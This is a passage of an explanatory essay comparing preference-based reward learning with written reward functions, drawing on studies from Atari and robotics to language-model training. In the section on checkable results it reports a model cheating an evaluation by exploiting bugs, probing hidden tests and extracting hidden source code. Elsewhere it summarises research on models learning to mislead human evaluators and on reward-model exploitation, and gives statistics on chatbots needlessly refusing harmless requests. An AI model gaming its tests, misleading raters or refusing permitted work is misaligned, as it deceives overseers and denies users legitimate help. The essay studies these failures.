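In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues extended the method to nine games and let the agent begin by imitating human players. They used up to 6,800 answers per game, most of them synthetic, and again scored agents by the game's own points. The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, answers alone led to no progress, because comparisons provide little information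 when every clip shows the agent failing in much the same way.

Human answers did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about the same in most of the other games. They did worse partly because people tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. The agent then got stuck repeating fruitless movements, like the agent in the earlier example that stayed on its stepping stone forever.

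In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised the character's death, which the game score does not. By the game score, this counts as an error in the reward model. Somebody who wanted the character to survive would call it a preference that the written reward had missed. The experiment can't settle which description is right, because the researchers had adopted the game score as the definition of success. (The game is also very sensitive to mistaken answers, so the penalty for death explains only part of the poor result.)

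### A robot that runs lying down

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a written reward that does not account for posture. The reward for Cheetah, a simulated robot that is supposed to run, depends only on forward speed and rises in proportion to it up to 10 metres per second. In one clip the robot stands still, and in another it reclines while moving forward. People would normally prefer the first clip, since lying down is hardly a step towards running, but the second earns a higher reward.

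Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step at full speed and each clip lasts 50 steps. A robot sliding on its back at half a metre per second earns 0.05 points per step, or 2.5 per clip, while a robot standing still earns nothing.

Hu and colleagues trained one agent on 100 human answers and another on answers from a program that followed the speed reward. The first agent ran more naturally, while the second moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over. Both agents learned from answers to queries, so both had any help that a learned reward gives with learning. The difference probably came from the content of the people's answers, which makes this better evidence than most of the Atari results that the written reward missed a preference.

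This is still one task, and the researchers both gave the answers and judged the videos. Querying also did worse when measured by the speed reward. An agent trained directly on that reward scored 812 on average, against 653 for Hu and colleagues' method with 100 synthetic answers. Training on the written reward also scored higher on the other tasks in their table of final scores. With more answers, spread over all of training, their method often learned faster than training on the written reward, and it ended with a higher score on one task.

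The missing preference was also easy to write down. The same set of benchmark tasks includes a walking robot whose reward has a term for keeping its torso upright, and a similar term might have stopped the Cheetah from reclining. The designer would first have had to realise that reclining was a problem, but watching a few clips would have been enough for that, without training a reward model.

### Checking a written reward against answers

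Queries can also improve a written reward without replacing it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a score that measures how well a reward function agrees with an expert's comparisons. For each pair of trajectories, the expert says which is better, and the designer calculates which gets the higher return. The coefficient is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

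where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward function treats as tied, and Y counts pairs that only the expert treats as tied. Full agreement gives 1 and full disagreement gives −1. Without ties, a reward function that agrees with the expert on 12 pairs out of 15 scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

This extends the earlier check with parked and crashed cars to any number of pairs, and a designer can recalculate the score each time she changes a weight. The returns also depend on the discount factor, so the score can reveal a badly chosen one.

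Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips, 15 of which the participants saw. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each trajectory, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. The researchers then measured how often the trained agent landed with at least one leg on the target pad.

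| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |
| Average number of changes to the weights | 50 | 44 |

People who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. In a group of five, an average of 20% with a standard error of 20 points is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. If one more person's reward had worked that often, the group's average would have doubled.

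Both groups had the expert's answers, so the experiment shows the value of summarising those answers in one number rather than of asking for them. The reward function that comes with Lunar Lander also led to a landing on the pad every time, so a good written reward existed, but most participants couldn't find one in about 50 attempts. This fits the earlier study of 30 reward designers, many of whom misstated a task with only four numbers.

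The researchers then let an algorithm choose the eight weights from the 148 comparisons. Weights fitted with the usual method led to landings on the pad 50% of the time, and weights fitted with their new method, Soft-TAC, led to landings there 70% of the time. Soft-TAC did significantly better than the participants without the coefficient and about as well as those with it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing an expert who answers queries with designers who revise a reward. The comparison was uneven, though, because the participants had to guess someone else's wishes from 15 pairs, while the algorithm had all 148.

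Unlike the usual method, Soft-TAC limits the penalty for answers that the model gets badly wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way is about 1.3 if the gap between the returns is 1, and about 10 if the gap is 10. A few answers that no weights can explain may then outweigh many that fit. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off at 2, however large the gap.

In Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, the choice of fitting method determined whether the fitted reward did better than the written one. The researchers fitted the weight for progress along the track to 1,429 comparisons, in which the faster lap always won. The standard reward sets this weight to 1. The usual method lowered it to 0.5, and the resulting agents were slightly slower, with an average best lap of 277.7 seconds against 276.0 for the standard reward. Soft-TAC raised the weight to 7, which brought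 the average down to 270.7 seconds. However, no person had judged any of these laps, and a designer could also have tried a weight of 7.

### Choosing among written rewards

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, combined written rewards and queries more closely. The user describes the aim in a sentence, such as winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The system then works in rounds:

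1. A language model writes ten reward functions as computer code.
2. A filter keeps the five with the highest alignment coefficient, based on comparisons from earlier rounds.
3. The system trains an agent on each of the five.
4. A model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs, and the system picks the best.
5. A person watches that agent and comments in ordinary language, and the language model uses the comment in the next round.

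After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent and compared it with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward function experts had refined over a long period. Each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's own drivers. The researchers counted an agent as finishing last if it spent too long touching other cars or off the course. They took these limits from the worst of five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy met them by definition.

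| | Ten rewards per round, human comments | One reward per round, human comments | Ten rewards per round, comments by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made the biggest difference to whether the agent kept within the limits. The gap between ten and three is unlikely to be chance, even with ten runs each. It is also some of the best evidence that people's feedback can improve behavior, because the researchers measured contact time and time off the course instead of relying on the commentator's opinion. But the commentator was one of the researchers and presumably knew how the test would measure good driving.

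People did little of the work, since the model that interpreted video made all the pairwise comparisons. It agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. Training five agents for 300 units each in each of four rounds took 6,000 units in total, four times a full GT Sophy training run. At the rate Ma and colleagues report, that is about 40 days on one high-end processor and a dozen game consoles.

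The alignment coefficient probably contributed little here. It needed about 100 comparisons to predict the winning agents with accuracy well above chance, and each round supplied only ten. For the same reason, a coefficient computed from a small set of pairs may mislead a designer who relies on it.

The successful and unsuccessful reward functions mostly had similar terms. When the researchers adjusted the weights in the other functions to match the best one as closely as possible, those functions correlated with it almost perfectly. Like human designers, the language model was good at identifying what matters in a race but unreliable at weighting it.

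### Adding a learned reward to a written one

Another option is to keep the written reward and add a learned one:

total reward = task reward + λ × learned reward,

where λ sets how much the learned part counts. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated off-road vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People answered 350 queries about pairs of routes and also ticked reasons for their choice, such as a safe distance from obstacles, a shorter path or smoother movement. The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons.

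With λ at 0.2, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. To find where the gain came from, the researchers trained the reward model with and without the reasons, and with and without a smoothing penalty that discourages large or rapidly changing rewards. Three annotators then chose between the runs in each pair without knowing which agent had produced which.

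| Training of the reward model | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Chosen by annotators, λ = 0.1 | Chosen by annotators, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33% | 23% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65% | 67% |
| With smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68% | 82% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67% | 80% |

Comparisons alone did not improve success. Adding reasons helped, but smoothing helped at least as much without requiring anything more from people. This makes sense because comparisons don't reliably fix a reward's scale, so a learned reward can easily be much larger than the task reward at some moments and negligible at others.

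The annotators judged blind, so they couldn't favour the new method on purpose. But the test covered only four scenes and the best version changes with λ, so differences of a few points mean little. The task reward also already had terms for closeness to obstacles and smooth control, and people's answers may have corrected the balance between these known concerns without adding a new one. Somebody also has to choose λ, which is one more weight to set, between the designer's numbers and other people's answers.

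### Why comparisons can beat ratings

Rating behaviour on a scale is almost the same as writing a reward by hand, since the person gives each behaviour a number. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses when an agent learns more from comparisons than from ratings. It considers single decisions, in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and gets a reward, and assumes that the agent learns from a fixed set of past answers.

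Earlier work usually treated a rating as the true reward plus a bias and some random noise. If each action can have its own bias, a rater may consistently score a worse action above the best one, and more ratings won't correct this. Ji and colleagues instead assume that

rating = h(r, ε),

where r is the true reward, ε is random noise and h is a fixed rule that describes the rater. They impose three conditions:

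- A truly better action gets a higher rating on average.
- The noise scatters ratings evenly above and below their average.
- The bias doesn't stretch or squeeze the scale too drastically.

In their example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average rating is r². An action worth 0.9 gets an average rating of 0.81, one worth 0.2 gets 0.04, and one worth 0.1 gets 0.01. The order is right, so with unlimited ratings the agent would still learn the best action. But the gap between the last two shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. If the noise stays the same, the agent needs about (0.1/0.03)² ≈ 11 times as many ratings to tell them apart.

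If people compare the two actions by their true rewards, then under the Bradley–Terry model they choose the better action 52.5% of the time, and the distortion in their ratings has no effect. Comparisons can therefore do better than ratings, and Ji and colleagues prove that they give a smaller loss when the bias in ratings is extreme.

If people also compare by the distorted values, the gap is 0.03 for comparisons too, and they choose the better action only 50.75% of the time. The margin over an even split is less than a third of what it was, so the agent again needs about 11 times as many answers. This matches Ji and colleagues' other main result, that comparisons have no provable advantage when both kinds of answer are equally biased and noisy.

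Under this theory, then, comparisons are better than ratings if people compare more fairly than they rate. Ji and colleagues consider this a reasonable explanation for why comparisons succeed in practice. The earlier study fits this explanation, since its lawyers ranked answers much better by comparing them than by scoring them against a rubric.

Ratings can also have a technical drawback. Christiano and colleagues gave one version of their system the exact total reward of each clip, with no human bias or error. On the robot tasks, it did much worse than a version that learned from comparisons, probably because rewards varied so much in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither version was consistently better.

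Distorted ratings can do more harm when a task has several steps, a case Ji and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover. Suppose one route has two steps worth 0.5 each and another has steps worth 0.9 and 0. The first route is better, by 1 to 0.9. But if each rating is the square of the step's true value, the totals become 0.5 and 0.81, and an agent trained on them takes the worse route even though the ratings rank the individual steps correctly. A designer who assigns a number to each event by feel could make the same mistake, while a person who compares the two complete routes could avoid it.

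### Conditions that favour querying

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise the behaviour, but no reward for it exists | Backflip and two similar behaviours, judged by the researchers | Good evidence that querying works, none that it beats a written attempt |
| The written reward omits something visible in a short clip | Cheetah, judged by the researchers | Weak: one clear case, which an extra term might fix |
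| Human answers also help the agent learn | Ant, Enduro and Beamrider, scored by the written reward | Mixed: human answers did worse than synthetic ones in three other games |
| The terms are roughly right, but the weights are not | Lunar Lander, Gran Turismo and off-road driving, scored mainly by separate measures | Moderate: small studies that agree |
| People compare more fairly than they rate | Ji and colleagues' theory, and the lawyers' judgements | Moderate for comparisons over ratings, indirect for querying over written rewards |

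The evidence is thus strongest for using queries to correct a written reward rather than replace it. The studies of this approach also use the fairest measures, since landings, contact time and blind choices aren't part of either method. But in all of them the designers had already chosen sensible reward terms, so they provide little evidence about concerns that nobody had thought of.

The Cheetah would be a good test of that. One group could spend an hour answering queries about clips, while another spent an hour revising the speed reward and watching the results. Strangers could then judge videos of both agents without knowing which was which. If the second group had added a term for posture within a few minutes, querying would have done better in this case only because it involved people looking at the robot.

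## Where querying does worse

Querying people tends to do worse than a written reward when a program can check the result, as it can for a mathematics problem with a known answer. Having people compare two solutions instead adds expense and possible mistakes, whereas asking them was a sensible way to teach a backflip because no one had a formula for one. A written reward also tends to do better when the rule is already known, when people can't judge what they see, and when their answers cover too few situations.

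### When a program can check the result

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the company DeepSeek, describes a prominent use of verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the result. The language model R1-Zero answered questions in mathematics, programming and logic. It earned an accuracy reward if its final answer matched the known answer or its code passed test cases. It also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

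For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm scored each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, programs graded about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

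The researchers gave two reasons for not using a learned reward model on these questions. They had seen language models exploit one during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also recommended rule-based checks wherever possible, calling them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

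A model's scores can rise even if it didn't learn from what the program checked. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, cites a finding that random and incorrect rewards can work like correct ones for some language models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

The accuracy reward also left out things people care about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which made no difference to whether the final answer was right. The researchers noticed this by reading the output. To reduce the mixing in the next model, R1, they added a reward term equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this term kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance on code.

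No program can check whether an essay is good, so DeepSeek used a learned reward for general questions in the last stage of training R1. In that stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general questions, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Most of its scores in mathematics and programming, which earlier stages had already raised, improved much less.

Language models can also cheat the programs that check them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules. For example, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and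 in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

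METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It was evaluating a finished model, so the results don't show what happens when such tests supply the reward in training. But a training reward that counted only passed tests would give full credit for a successful cheat, while a person who read the code might object.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check whatever they can, such as whether an answer meets a length limit or passes unit tests, and a language model to compare answers on everything else. A failed check can subtract points or rule an answer out. The paper reports that this worked better in training than a reward model that gives a single learned score.

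### When the rule is already known

Sometimes designers have already agreed on a rule, and the people who label examples only have to pass it on. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of teaching OpenAI's chatbots a written policy on which requests to refuse and how, for example with a short apology and no moralising.

In the first method, annotators who had labelled similar conversations for months rated four answers to each of about 6,700 requests, and the researchers added these ratings to the reward model's training data. In the second, a language model judged simple statements about each answer, such as whether it contained an apology or criticised the user. The reward was

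total reward = learned helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is mostly the estimated probability that one statement is true, and each w is its weight. People's comparisons had supplied the helpfulness reward in both methods, so the experiment tests only how best to convey the safety policy.

Researchers who knew the policy well then judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, 2ab/(a + b).

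| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused 15% of harmless requests. F1 gives equal weight to safety and to avoiding needless refusals, which is itself a judgment about how to trade one off against the other. Anyone who thinks an unsafe answer is much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer this model.

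The first model trained on those labels had been far worse, refusing every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the safety data, which contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones because only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal for annotators to rate badly. This imbalance was enough to cause the problem even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers repaired the labels by adding bad refusals from a list of about 50, and the table shows the repaired version. The written rules didn't have this problem because they penalised a needless refusal whenever the chatbot produced one in training.

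Annotators can also add preferences the designers didn't intend. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions.

The rules still needed weights, which Mu and colleagues fitted to artificial answers they had ranked according to the policy. Hand-set weights gave an F1 of about 93% on a medium-sized model, compared with 94.1% for the fitted weights. Comparisons were therefore useful for choosing the weights, even without querying people.

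The method also requires a capable language model to judge the statements. The smallest model the researchers tried judged them correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. The researchers acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as producing a good essay. They suggest using rules for faults that are easy to state and human preferences for the rest.

### When raters cannot judge

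If people can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, a reward based on their approval can rise either because more answers are correct or because the wrong ones are more convincing. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval of 65%. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60%, approval rises to 70%. Approval also rises to 70% if the share of correct answers stays the same but the wrong answers become convincing enough that raters approve half of them.

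*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

After training, people approved of more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Evaluators found some of the trained model's invented evidence more convincing than the untrained model's. In programming, the share of wrong programs that people approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

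In the programming task, the reward came from automatic tests rather than human answers. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This part of the study is therefore evidence about weak automatic checks at least as much as about human approval. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models did become more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

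These results may not be reliable, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may be responsible for much of the effect. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but question whether this study shows models acting on it.

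Raters can often judge better with more time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, which people could not answer reliably in three minutes. If nobody can judge a result even with unlimited time, a designer will also struggle to write a reward for it, unless a program can check it.

### When the examples are narrow

A reward model can predict all of people's answers correctly and still reward the wrong thing. In the video game CoinRun, the character has to collect a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains that an agent trained on this game can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. A reward model could make the same mistake. If people preferred clips in which the character got the coin, a model that only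 rewarded moving right might predict all of their preferences correctly.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that, on three benchmark tasks, rewards learned from preferences picked up misleading patterns and failed to produce the desired behaviour. The paper describes itself as the first systematic study of this problem in learned rewards.

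Some misleading patterns arise by chance, and more comparisons will expose them. Suppose each clip has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, and the two clips in a pair always differ on all of them. After 10 comparisons, there is an 86% chance that at least one irrelevant feature perfectly separates the preferred clips from the others. After 20 comparisons, the chance is about 0.2%. But if the coin is always on the right, no number of comparisons will show whether people prefer reaching the coin or moving right until someone moves the coin.

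An agent with a written reward can also learn to run to the right, but the reward still gives points for the coin, so the designer can move the coins and train again. If a reward model has learned to reward running to the right, retraining the agent this way won't help until people have answered queries about the new levels.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a related failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent and a reward model together in the usual loop, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the reward described the task, the new agent should also have learned to do it.

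In one experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the original agent practised for between 1 million and 8 million steps while its reward model was learning, with the number of comparisons held fixed. With more practice, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on its reward model performed worse. The researchers suggest that when an agent practises a lot between rounds of queries, nearly all the clips show it running well, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with.

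A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent had to stay in the inner one. The original agents rarely left this room, so there was little evidence about the outer one. The reward model sometimes predicted higher rewards in the outer room than anywhere in the inner one. Some new agents went to the outer room and earned almost nothing under the true reward, although about as many did substantially better than the original agents. Averaging five reward models led to fewer extreme errors, so every new agent did at least as well as the original.

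A program answered the queries in both experiments, and the tasks were simple. There was also no significant harm from extra practice in the grid tasks. A designer who only needs the original robot can keep it and throw the reward model away. The failure matters if she wants to reuse the reward for a new robot, which a correct written reward would let her do.

### When training pushes too hard

Every reward model makes errors, which a language model can learn to exploit during training. Suppose a reward model rates most answers fairly well, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the highest possible score and makes the answer useless. A simple way to use the reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The system picks a trick answer 1% of the time with 10 answers, 63% of the time with 1,000,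 and 99% of the time with 5,000. As n grows, the average score of the chosen answers keeps rising, while their true quality rises at first and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and fitted smaller reward models to its answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. For best-of-n sampling, quality as judged by the large model followed the curve

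quality = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence. The coefficient α describes the gain at the start, and β how quickly errors eat into it. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2. Choosing the best of about 6 answers improves quality by 0.75, the best of about 150 by 1, and the best of about 22,000 by only 0.75, although the reward model's score is highest in that last case. In the experiments, quality peaked higher with reward models that were larger or fitted to more data.

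DeepSeek ran into overoptimisation while training R1. It had fitted a reward model for helpfulness to 66,000 pairs of answers, which its own language model V3 had judged. To reduce bias, the researchers had V3 judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Even so, when they trained on this reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The case shows that models can exploit a learned reward, but because V3 judged the pairs, it doesn't show how quickly models would exploit a reward fitted to people's judgements.

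McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which a reward model predicted human preferences less accurately for answers it scored higher. Training makes those answers more common.

Written rewards can be overoptimised too. Wen and colleagues cite the well-known example of a boat in a video game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because this earned points. A designer can look for such loopholes by reading a short formula, but finding them in a neural network is much harder. However, she can correct a learned reward during training, as often as she has the resources to collect more answers and retrain. She can also stop training early, or penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

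### When people disagree

Most reward models are fitted as if one person had given all the answers. Suppose half the users of a household robot would accept a detour of up to 2 extra minutes to keep the carpet clean, and the other half would accept up to 20. They all answer consistently, and the queries evenly cover detours of 0 to 22 extra minutes. Everyone chooses the detours under 2 minutes, half choose those between 2 and 20, and nobody chooses those over 20.

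Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these answers gives a rate of 11 minutes, which matches no user's preference. The robot will take a detour of 10 extra minutes, although half the users would have crossed the carpet. It will also cross the carpet to avoid a detour of 12 extra minutes, although the other half mind. Asking more people from the same two groups would only narrow the uncertainty around that estimate.

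Another problem arises when a majority gains a little and a minority loses a lot. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 point each if the robot crosses the carpet, and 40% lose 10 points each. Crossing then lowers the average by 3.4 points per user. If people always choose what they prefer, 60% of the answers favour crossing, so the reward model scores it higher than the detour. But if they choose with the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the first group favours crossing only 73% of the time, and the second almost never does. Only 44% of all answers then favour crossing, so the reward model scores the detour higher. Whether the robot crosses the carpet could therefore depend on how consistently the majority answers.

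Raters also disagree because some of them make mistakes. When Wen and colleagues asked people whether programs were correct, the correlation between different people's judgements was only 0.63, although every program was either right or wrong. An ordinary reward model can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from a conflict of values.

A written reward doesn't resolve the conflict either, because its designer has to choose a single rate, probably her own. The rate is at least visible in her formula, so users can challenge it. Queries can reveal that users disagree if the designer looks at each person's answers before pooling them. She can then fit a separate reward for each household if each has its own robot, but if users share a robot, somebody has to decide whose preference counts or how to compromise.

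### What the answers cost

The human time that querying requires depends mainly on how long each answer takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked quickly, answering 5,500 queries about an Atari game in five to eight hours. A designer could easily spend that long writing and testing a reward function.

Judging text takes longer. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgement about a reading question and $1.50 for each wrong one. At those rates, 66,000 judgements, one for each pair in DeepSeek's helpfulness data, would cost between $99,000 and $198,000. At three minutes each, they would take 3,300 hours. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the computing cost of training R1-Zero and R1, including creating the data, at $294,000. DeepSeek avoided paying for human judgements by using V3, but its reward model therefore learned V3's judgements rather than people's.

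Changing a rule can also mean paying for labels again. In OpenAI's experiment, the annotators rated about 27,000 answers. For the written rules, the researchers labelled 518 answers themselves, and fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop. They could correct a misjudged statement by editing an instruction, which immediately applied the correction to all the data. Correcting the human labels could mean discarding some and collecting more, often after a full training run had revealed the mistake.

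With only 518 rated answers, the human-feedback method had an F1 of 81.5% on a medium-sized model, compared with 85.7% for the full set of human labels and 94.1% for the rules. This comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets of 518. Each label for the rules also took more work, since the researchers had to judge every statement about an answer separately.

The rules required a lot of work beyond the 518 labels. Before the experiment, people had to agree on a detailed policy. The researchers then revised the instructions for each statement several times, and during training a large language model had to judge every answer to a safety-related request. Numeric rewards can also take a lot of work to test, as participants in the Lunar Lander study found.

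A designer who writes her own reward can still check it with a few comparisons. A person working as fast as Christiano and colleagues' contractors could compare the 148 pairs of clips from the Lunar Lander study in about ten minutes.
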